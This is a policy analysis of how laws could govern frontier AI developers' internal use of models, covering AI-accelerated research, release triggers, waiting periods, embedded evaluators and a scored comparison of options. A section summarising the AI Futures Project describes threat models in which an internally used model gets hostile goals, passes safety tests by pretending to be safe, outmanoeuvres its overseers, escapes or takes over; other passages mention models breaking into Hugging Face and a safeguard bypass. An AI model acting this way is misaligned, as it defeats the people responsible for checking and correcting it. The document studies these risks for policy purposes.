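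People can also be the bottleneck. Kwa, a METR researcher who analysed Anthropic's figures on its own research, considers a case where every project needs a fixed amount of non-coding work. If that work takes half of a researcher's time, instant coding can at most double the researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the limit disappears once AI can do the non-coding work too. Until then, a company could produce many times more code without its research speeding up nearly as much.

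Diminishing returns are already part of r, since r measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. But r could start above 1 and fall as researchers use up the best ideas, in which case growth would speed up for a few doublings and then fade. Those few doublings could be enough to cause the problem for a release trigger.

### What AI research agents can do

The evidence from 2026 is about partial automation, so it can show how close companies are to the situation in the model but can't give a value for r. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026), which estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help, grouped by how long each task would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results.

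| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

That is a large improvement in seven months. The results varied a lot by type of work. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

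It is easy to read too much into these figures. They cover tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, presumably ones they thought agents might manage. Even if agents could instantly do 46% of everything OpenAI's researchers do, the researchers would still have to do the other 54%, so the work would go about 1.9 times as fast. A six-month team research project also involves decisions that no four-hour task contains, such as when to give up on an idea.

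OpenAI evidently finds the agents worth paying for. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top figure at $23,000. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

Agents could do well on short tasks and still make poor researchers. They might reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt or prefer their own output to better work by humans. That preference would matter a great deal in an automated laboratory, where models would judge one another's ideas with nobody to correct them. But an agent can often test a training idea by running it and seeing whether the score improves.

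Staff surveys suggest that AI already makes researchers much more productive, though they are weak evidence. In Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, employees estimated a roughly fourfold gain in productivity, but the company advised caution about the number. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's earlier use of a survey in a February risk report because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. This matters for lawmakers because a duty that begins only at full automation could also begin too late.

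### Did progress speed up in 2026?

If AI is speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes it as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026). The figures seem to show that improvement is speeding up.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 60% gives 0.51. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the test.

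Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. The typical probability that a model gave to the right next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the speed-up is between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

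The timing is consistent with AI improving AI, but ordinary human research could also explain it. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of that research at once. OpenAI also had plenty of room to train on more chips. Its president similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't insist that this explanation is correct, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat, which seems right. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help distinguish better methods from larger training runs.

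The figures also have problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI used little test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

A more basic problem is that pretraining loss leaves out much of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same general point for Anthropic and publishes the company's own loss curve,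 which also seems to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor METR's shows a matching break in its trend in early 2026. METR staff suggest, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, and that using them better can raise test scores without changing the loss.

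Capabilities did speed up earlier. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, mostly covering coding and mathematics. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, with models trained to reason improving two to three times as fast as those that weren't. A curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, as an intelligence explosion would in the simple model, predicted new results less well overall, although the data couldn't exclude several kinds of accelerating curve. So by April there was a clear one-time increase in speed, with a known cause, and no good sign that AI progress was accelerating itself.

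### What outsiders could learn about Anthropic

The closest outside look at the question so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers got unusually good access to the company. They could share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

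Outsiders have therefore argued over the graphs that METR could publish. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew one of them in several ways and concluded that Anthropic's progress had probably been about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026, and about twice the old rate more recently. It lists other possible causes, including heavier spending on AI agents and noise. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as a possible cause, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor.

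nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that the blogger began in 2024, offers a neater alternative. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents for that because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of reasoning later. This is hard to test, because Anthropic's coding models also became much better in late 2025.

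The people with the best access to the evidence are more certain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, primarily because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki also warned that this acceleration is dangerous and called for mandatory safety rules. AI executives gain when investors think their models are powerful, and critics suspect these executives of wanting rules their competitors can't afford. But they have also seen the data METR couldn't publish, and they are asking to slow a business that earns them a great deal of money.

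AI is very probably speeding up AI research at the leading companies now, perhaps enough to double the pace of progress at one of them. Much of the work still requires people, and no published evidence shows that each doubling is taking steadily less time. An intelligence explosion inside one company is a real possibility that nobody outside the company can currently track.

### What probability would justify acting early

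A duty can be worth having even if an explosion is unlikely, as long as the harm the duty prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. Let p be the yearly chance of disaster, e the share of that chance that the duty removes, L the loss from a disaster, and C the yearly cost of the duty. The duty is worth having when p × e × L is greater than C, so the break-even probability is C / (e × L).

The previous section estimated that a light duty to test models and report on their internal use would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue about $5.9 million a year, or $59 million for ten such developers. A report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, so suppose this duty removes just 1% of the risk. Suppose also that a heavy duty, such as a permit that holds back every new model, costs $10 billion a year in delayed products and research and removes 10% of the risk.

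Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The table uses a loss of $300 billion for a disaster of that kind and $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of the world's annual output, for a worse one.

| Duty | Break-even yearly probability if the loss is $300 billion | Break-even yearly probability if the loss is $10 trillion |
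|---|---|---|
| Light: testing and reports | 2% | 0.06% |
| Heavy: a permit that causes delay | 33% | 1% |

The probability of disaster depends on more than r. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a company fully automates AI research within five years, a 50% chance that r is then above 1, a 25% chance that the company keeps its models in-house long enough for many doublings, and a 10% chance that this ends in disaster. Multiplying these gives 0.5% over five years, or about 0.1% a year. These numbers are invented, and readers can substitute their own. With these numbers, the light duty is worth its cost against the $10 trillion disaster, but the heavy duty isn't.

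Anyone who thinks the outcome could be human extinction or a permanent dictatorship will find $10 trillion far too low. If the loss is large enough, even the heavy duty passes at a tiny probability. But so does almost any other rule, including one that doesn't work, so it's unwise to base a case on the size of the loss alone. The calculation also leaves out harm that a heavy duty could do, such as slowing safety research or giving the lead to a less careful company or another country.

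Waiting for clearer evidence is the natural alternative, and it works well if r is low. But the slow and fast cases look much alike for the first six months, and legislatures take longer than that to act. California took 19 months to get from the first draft of SB 1047 to a signature on SB 53, while the formula reaches its breaking point in 14.5 months in the fast case above.

A light duty would also help settle the argument, because lawmakers would learn how much of a company's research AI does and whether efficiency is doubling faster than it used to. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because competitors might use it. A confidential report to a government would largely avoid that problem, and officials could see an acceleration while there was still time to respond.

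## Predicting what developers will hold back

The estimates so far assume that the law doesn't affect which models a developer releases or when. A release trigger could change that. If duties begin only at release, a company can postpone them by waiting or avoid them by never releasing. Either choice widens the internal-public gap, which is how far the best model a developer uses internally is ahead of its best released one.

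Defenders of a release trigger reply that companies have much stronger reasons to release a model than to hold it back to avoid a duty. A model that nobody can buy earns nothing, customers go to rivals, and researchers like to work on products that people have heard of. This is a good answer when the duty is light, but a weaker one when complying takes a long time.

### When staying internal pays

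Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $150 million a month until its successor replaces it, and preparing it for customers would cost $200 million. The profit from releasing it is the extra monthly revenue times the number of months it is on sale, minus the preparation cost.

| Duty at release | Profit if the successor comes after six months | Profit if the successor comes after two months |
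|---|---|---|
| None | $700 million | $100 million |
| Tests and a report costing $6 million | $694 million | $94 million |
| Permit that takes one month | $550 million | Loss of $50 million |
| Permit that takes five months | Loss of $50 million | The successor arrives before the permit |

A company facing a loss would do better to skip the release and use the model only to build the next one. These invented figures leave out a lot. For example, a company could shorten the wait by applying for the permit while still training the model. But the figures show that the wait matters much more than the paperwork, and that the same permit discourages release more when new models replace old ones faster.

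How long a developer holds back a model also depends heavily on competition. A company without a close rival can wait a long time, but a rival's product can quickly prompt a release. Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021. No AI law prevented its release, but Google didn't open a chatbot built on it to the public until March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Rivals are fairly close at the moment, which pushes companies towards release. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have models in the same class as Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Investors also push companies towards release. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when US export controls shut off Claude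 Fable 5, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, thought the order could make investors less enthusiastic.

Recruitment is a weaker argument, because it can favour keeping models in-house. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* lists access to the newest models as an advantage of working at a frontier company. That advantage grows if nobody outside the company can use them.

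In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects whichever company is in the lead to have less commercial incentive to release its models. He lists the work that a release requires, including misuse filters, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud providers and legal review. The company also has to train the model for things customers want, such as designing slides, that don't help its own AI research. All this slows the research down. A company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first also has less reason to care about this year's sales. It may also fear that each release will turn more of the public against it as AI takes over more jobs.

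Patel's prediction about what companies will do may be wrong. But most of the costs he lists would exist without any AI law, so the gap could widen even if legislators removed every duty that applies at release. He proposes requiring companies to release a model before they use it to build its successor.

### The argument against delaying release alone

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made the most direct case against delay in *Beware delaying public deployment*. The paper appeared in 2026, while the government was restricting both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

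In the post's scenario, a company uses an AI in-house to do AI research, and this AI builds a more capable one. The company then releases the new AI. If the new AI is able to take over the world and has that goal, it does. Otherwise, the company puts it to work on research and the cycle repeats. A check at release may come too late to prevent the takeover, even though the takeover happens after release, because the dangerous model got its goals earlier, during internal use, from the model that built it.

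According to the post, a company could in theory keep such a model in-house until it was safe, but this is very unlikely to work. The model might pass safety tests by pretending to be safe, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Competitors would pressure the company to sell something so useful. The model could also escape, or thieves could steal its weights and deploy it.

Delaying release also harms outsiders. The public and most officials find out later what AI can do, and safety researchers have to study and work with weaker models. The few people with access gain power over everyone else. Sharing the model with selected partners brings only some of the benefits of a full release. The post therefore recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

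The point about outsiders is easier to support than the one about takeover, which depends on AI doing most of the research and on how fast capability would compound. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, two governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Three days after launch, the US government acted in response to a technique for bypassing them. Anthropic considered the technique minor, but it illustrates how release can reveal weaknesses that testing missed. Kwon and Casper add that companies often make real improvements once a problem becomes public, and that they don't face this pressure when they use a model internally.

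Still, a company can tell outsiders about a model without releasing it. Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Mythos Preview while keeping the model from the public. A law could require that kind of disclosure, though outsiders would have to rely on what the company chose to test.

### What the post concedes

The post concedes that holding back the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe would probably reduce the danger in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because defenders also learn from using the models and a sudden jump in public capability could catch them unprepared. In the longer run, the post argues, delay is probably harmful. It also argues that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than computer attacks, but that a model can refuse to help with them without hindering defenders as much.

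The post says the biggest downside of release is plausibly that it speeds up AI research across the field. Competitors can use a released model to automate their own research or train their models on its output, which shrinks the leader's advantage. Safeguards that block such use might help. The post also accepts that delaying release could be a first step towards slowing internal use, and it is "far from confident" that policies causing delay do more harm than good.

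The post's least convincing claim is that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos Preview soon after training it. By early June, about 50 organisations had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and Anthropic reported that fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. Criminals with the same model could have found many of the same flaws. The post's main reason for an early release is that the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That may be true, but a wave of attacks on hospitals and banks would be bad enough to justify waiting a few months.

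The post lists the EU AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that have delayed release or could delay it. It also raises the concern that liability for harm would delay release without affecting internal use, because internal use "doesn't cause direct harm". OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face within weeks, so liability could affect internal use too.

For someone drafting rules, the argument counts against duties that begin at release and take a long time to meet. It is a weak argument against requiring a short report, and it gives no reason to leave internal use unregulated.

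### What has delayed releases so far

The recent delays had different causes, and the public debate often mixes them up.

| Model | Delay | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | From internal use to release in March 2023 | About six months | The company's choice |
| Claude Mythos Preview | From internal use on February 24, 2026, to the announcement of partner access on April 7 | Six weeks | The company's choice |
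| Mythos-class models | From that announcement to the launch of Fable 5 on June 9 | Nine weeks | The company's choice |
| Claude Fable 5 | Off the market from June 12 to July 1 | 19 days | A binding government order |
| GPT-5.6 | From limited preview on June 26 to public launch on July 9 | 13 days | A government request, possibly with a threat behind it |

GPT-4 came out before any of the AI laws discussed here, so none of them can have caused the six months it spent in-house before release. Pistillo finds that developers also used Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them. Some internal use before release is therefore normal, and part of it is testing that outsiders would want developers to do.

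Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview under its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June.

Anthropic stated in the system card that its own safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. No AI law required it either. Restricting access to partners did not exempt Anthropic from SB 53's transparency report, because partner access triggers that duty. The company still gave up general sales, which is good evidence that a company may hold back a model for reasons unrelated to regulation.

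The AI Futures post counts Mythos as withheld for "4 months and counting". That is right for the original preview, but the public got a model of the same class after 15 weeks, when Fable 5 launched. The post also describes the export controls as delaying Fable 5's deployment, although the model was already on sale. Kahn and Anthropic both say that the government in effect forced a recall.

Sources disagree about how voluntary the GPT-5.6 delay was. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company limited access at the government's request and objects to such a process becoming "the long-term default". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies given access first, while OpenAI says only that it had shared their names with the government. Tom's Hardware relays a claim that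 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without approval.

The White House denied that OpenAI needed permission. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), an official points to a June 2 executive order that rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. But according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick had written a week earlier that his office worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI had just seen the government shut down its rival's best model, so it probably would not have treated a request as optional.

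This pressure on OpenAI applied to release and, unlike the order against Anthropic, did not restrict internal use. The AI Futures post warns about this combination, although the delay was short, at 13 days.

The gap seems to have grown since then. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and arguments over whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. Mills also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

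Most of Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't measure the gap they describe. But neither company disputed it in the responses she quotes. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The employees worry that nobody can control these models well enough to release them, which would be a reason to hold them back under any law.

None of these delays can be traced to a law whose duties begin at release. This lends some support to the case for a release trigger, but those laws have so far required little more than a report, so we can't infer from them how developers would respond to a long permit process.

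### Signs that a trigger is causing delay

Drafters should first watch for previews that last longer and admit more customers, since a preview can become a substantial business. Project Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations, and Anthropic set prices for using the model after participants' free credits ran out. If the law counted only general availability as release, a developer could sell to thousands of companies in a "preview" without taking on any of the duties tied to release, a problem that California's definition of deployment avoids.

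Developers may also increasingly sell a model's output without releasing the model. Mills describes some people who want companies to keep frontier models internal and offer outsiders the benefits through products for business, science and mathematics. Frequent releases can be misleading. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.8 on sale while Mythos Preview was still restricted, so a regulator who only counted new products would have missed the gap between the two models.

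Comparing release dates across markets is a better test of a law's effect than looking for longer delays alone, since a company may also be waiting for better safeguards or more chips. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had received too little information. A similar lag after new AI duties took effect would suggest that those duties caused it. It would also suggest that tying duties to release in one market mostly delays release there, because the company can still earn money elsewhere.

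Regulators could also compare companies just above and below a threshold such as SB 53's $500 million in revenue. If waits before release grew only for the companies above it, the law would be the likely cause. But there are so few frontier developers that one unusual model could distort the result.

The companies themselves have the most direct evidence. A regulator could ask each developer when employees first used a model, when the first outsider got access, when its safeguards were ready and when it went on general sale. If the safeguards were ready in March but the company had to wait until June for a permit to sell the model, the permit requirement delayed the sale by three months.

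## Choosing a starting point and testing it on one model

If a permit is holding back sales, a legislature can make the duty lighter, start it earlier or apply it to the company instead of to each model. It has roughly seven options, which it can combine.

Release-only duties are the lightest option. A legislature can also require developers to report to the government serious incidents during training, testing or internal use. It can add confidential assessments of internal use, which are due even if nothing has gone wrong. SB 53 contains a version of all three duties. The heavier options are company-wide duties, embedded evaluators, waiting periods before a new model may do certain work, and permission before training. Most proposals from the second half of 2026 concern these heavier options.

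### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want a law to apply to companies based on their annual spending on AI research or computing. They count five to ten American firms that build frontier systems. Such a law could cover everything these firms do, including work not tied to a particular model, such as guarding valuable training methods or watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems.

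Their approach avoids a problem with computing thresholds that matters a great deal if AI starts designing AI. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it to discover a much more efficient design. The developer then trains a better model with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of California's threshold. Should the new model count because a covered model designed it? What if human researchers did half of the work? Ball and Ramakrishnan raise questions like these, and also ask whether to count failed training runs and the computing that produces synthetic data. They expect states to answer differently. A law that covers the company covers both models without having to settle these questions.

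But this only settles whom the law covers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what duties it should impose. In the comparison below, "company duties" means duties that apply all the time, such as keeping a safety framework and paying for regular audits. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes similar duties, which would add regular reports on a developer's overall risks and regular independent evaluation to what California and New York already require.

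Six companies have accepted company-wide controls on paper. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

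The Accord has no legal force. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes the commitments as voluntary. Still, the six companies signed a text whose controls begin during training, so they would have trouble arguing later that such controls can't work.

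### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator doesn't need a legal definition of first internal use, because the evaluator can see employees using the model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* distinguishes several levels of access, the lowest being to read what the company publishes. With more access, an auditor can ask the company questions or have it run tests. An auditor with employee-level access can look through the company's systems, as METR did at Anthropic. With still more access, auditors can work inside the company or measure its computing directly, for example with devices attached to its network.

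Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, compares the idea to bank supervision, in which government examiners work on site. Parekh spent two decades at Goldman Sachs and finds this part of Amodei's plan the most familiar. Bank examiners work for the government, whereas METR, under a voluntary scheme, had to let Anthropic redact most of its best evidence. A law would have to give evaluators the right to tell the regulator what they find, even when they can't tell the public.

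### Amodei's plan

Earlier in 2026, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly asked for measures such as transparency laws because nothing more had felt possible. His plan of November 30 goes much further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
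- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and also a training run or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly an employee's access would check whether safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes.
- **A speed limit.** A significantly more capable model could not help improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
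- **Pacing.** An agency could stop a company from training or deploying models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh thinks the testing and pacing principles together come close to a "license to train". That is fair, but the default would differ. If the agency does nothing, a company has to wait if it needs a licence but can go ahead if the agency only has a power to block.

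Anthropic's earlier proposals were milder. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require testing, outside evaluators and disclosure. Its draft federal bill, which Sacks criticised in October, would let a court block a dangerous release, but the developer could still use the blocked model to build the next one. The November plan also covers internal use and calls for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions.

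The capability thresholds need institutions that hardly exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this criticism of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, finding that it specified how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how anyone would measure models, set thresholds or assess compliance. Amodei's fifth principle depends on the same missing work.

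Anthropic has also taken some steps without waiting for a law, which Amodei calls experiments. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models, though it can use the model for safety and security work immediately. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) adds that the company delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve.

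The pause on releases illustrates the problem with a release trigger. If duties began only at general release, the pause would postpone all of them, but the company could use the unreleased model to build its successor after two weeks.

OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, proposing shared limits on how capable AI becomes. According to Parekh, they did not specify a waiting period, a role for government or a means of enforcement.

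### How a waiting period could work

A waiting period before internal deployment needs a start date that the company can't move. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes using a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one number in the model's weights produces a different hash, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The developer would send an auditor the hash of a checkpoint, then test that checkpoint for a fixed number of days, initially 10 and possibly 90 later. During that period, employees could use it only for safety testing.

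The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum capability level would keep most harmless models exempt, and developers who wrongly said a model wasn't covered would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

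Developers could keep training during the wait. annawang worries that if the wait also blocked training, developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing and save up improvements to apply all at once later. Allowing training makes the rule easier to follow but weaker. After an initial 60-day wait, a company that files a new checkpoint every day could always do research with a model that is only 60 days old.

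A hash shows which file the company submitted and when, but not whether employees are using a different one. To find that out, the auditor would also have to check what is running on the company's computers.

The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer version, allowing AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies would probably release a model well before then, so the public would get it before the company could use it for AI research. The group calls this a "negative internal-public gap". Auditors would have to decide whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. The group would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them.

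Another way to slow AI research is to cap the share of a company's computing power it may spend on improving capabilities. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

### How much time a wait buys

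During a 60-day wait, the company keeps doing research with its previous model, so it loses less than 60 days of progress. If the new model would make research 20% faster, 60 days with the old one achieve as much as 50 days with the new one, so the company loses 10 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses 30 days. A wait therefore has the most effect when models are improving fast, which is also when it's most useful.

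Two forecasts apply this logic to a whole series of models, one in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and the other in Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Forecast | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
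| 14 days | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14 days | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 days | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 days | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The forecasts agree fairly well, but both use models from the AI Futures Project, so they don't confirm each other independently. Lifland also assumes the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027, an assumption he calls generous. If a law covered only "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could make many small improvements without waiting.

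Some critics find this far too weak. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses control and that no progress happens during each 14-day wait, which would delay the loss of control by 84 days in total. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Lifland welcomes the longer wait but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about a third of a year, less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped in September slowing down might provide.

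Others find the plan too strong because they worry about regulatory capture and the race with China. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, so a delay of 3.5 to five months could use up most or all of it. The group replies that Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods, and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Companies could also use the time to protect their models from theft. This reply is reasonable for a wait of two or three months, but for a much longer wait it depends on a single estimate that nobody can test in advance.

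### Scoring the options

In the table below, 1 is the worst score and 5 the best. Higher scores for research and overreach mean a lighter burden on research and less room for overreach. The evidence score reflects how well people have documented the harm each option addresses. The scores are rough judgments, and readers may want to change some of them.

| Option | Visibility | Research | Evidence of harm | Overreach | Reach over an intelligence explosion | Total |
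|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release-only duties | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Release duties plus incident reports | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Confidential internal-use assessments | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| Company duties | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Embedded evaluators | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| Waiting periods | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Permission before training | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 11 |

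**Visibility.** Release-only duties get 5 because anyone can see a public release. Incident reports get 4 because a victim may speak up, as Hugging Face did, but some victims never notice. Confidential assessments get 3 because a regulator can tell when one is missing but can't easily tell when one is false. Company duties get 4 because spending appears in a company's accounts. Embedded evaluators also get 4 because they see the work themselves, although a company may try to hide things from them. A waiting period gets 3 because a hash has a date, but outsiders can't see whether employees are waiting. Permission before training also gets 3 because large chip purchases are hard to hide, but a company can start a small run and extend it later.

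**Research.** Neither release-only duties nor incident reports burden an experiment that goes well, so both get 5. Assessments, company duties and evaluators take up staff time but don't stop work, so they get 4. A waiting period keeps researchers from using their best model for capabilities research for weeks or months, though safety work can continue, so it gets 2. Permission before training gets 1 because an official can prevent the research altogether.

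**Evidence of harm.** Duties tied to release get 5 because released products have already helped people commit fraud and discriminate. Incident reports also get 5 because they cover events like the break-ins of 2026. Assessments and company duties get 3 because the worst of those break-ins happened in cybersecurity tests, and the known cases from everyday internal use are much milder. Evaluators get 4 because companies working alone have missed serious problems, such as Anthropic's January break-in.

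Waiting periods and permission before training get a 2 because they mainly address runaway self-improvement, which nobody has observed. AI already seems to be speeding up research, though faster progress isn't a harm in itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI causes perhaps 80% of the rough doubling in Anthropic's pace. They now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that companies are moving rapidly towards automated research, but find it less clear how much this will speed up capabilities.

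On overreach, release-only duties, incident reports and assessments all get 4 because officials see only a product, an accident or a summary, though a legislature can always expand a law later. Company duties get 3 because they give officials a say over the whole business. Evaluators get 3 because they see trade secrets but can't give orders. A waiting period also gets 3 because, although it applies equally to every frontier company, Amodei would let an agency lengthen it. Permission before training gets 1 because a government could use permits to punish a company it dislikes, just as the AI Futures Project warns it could with case-by-case risk assessments.

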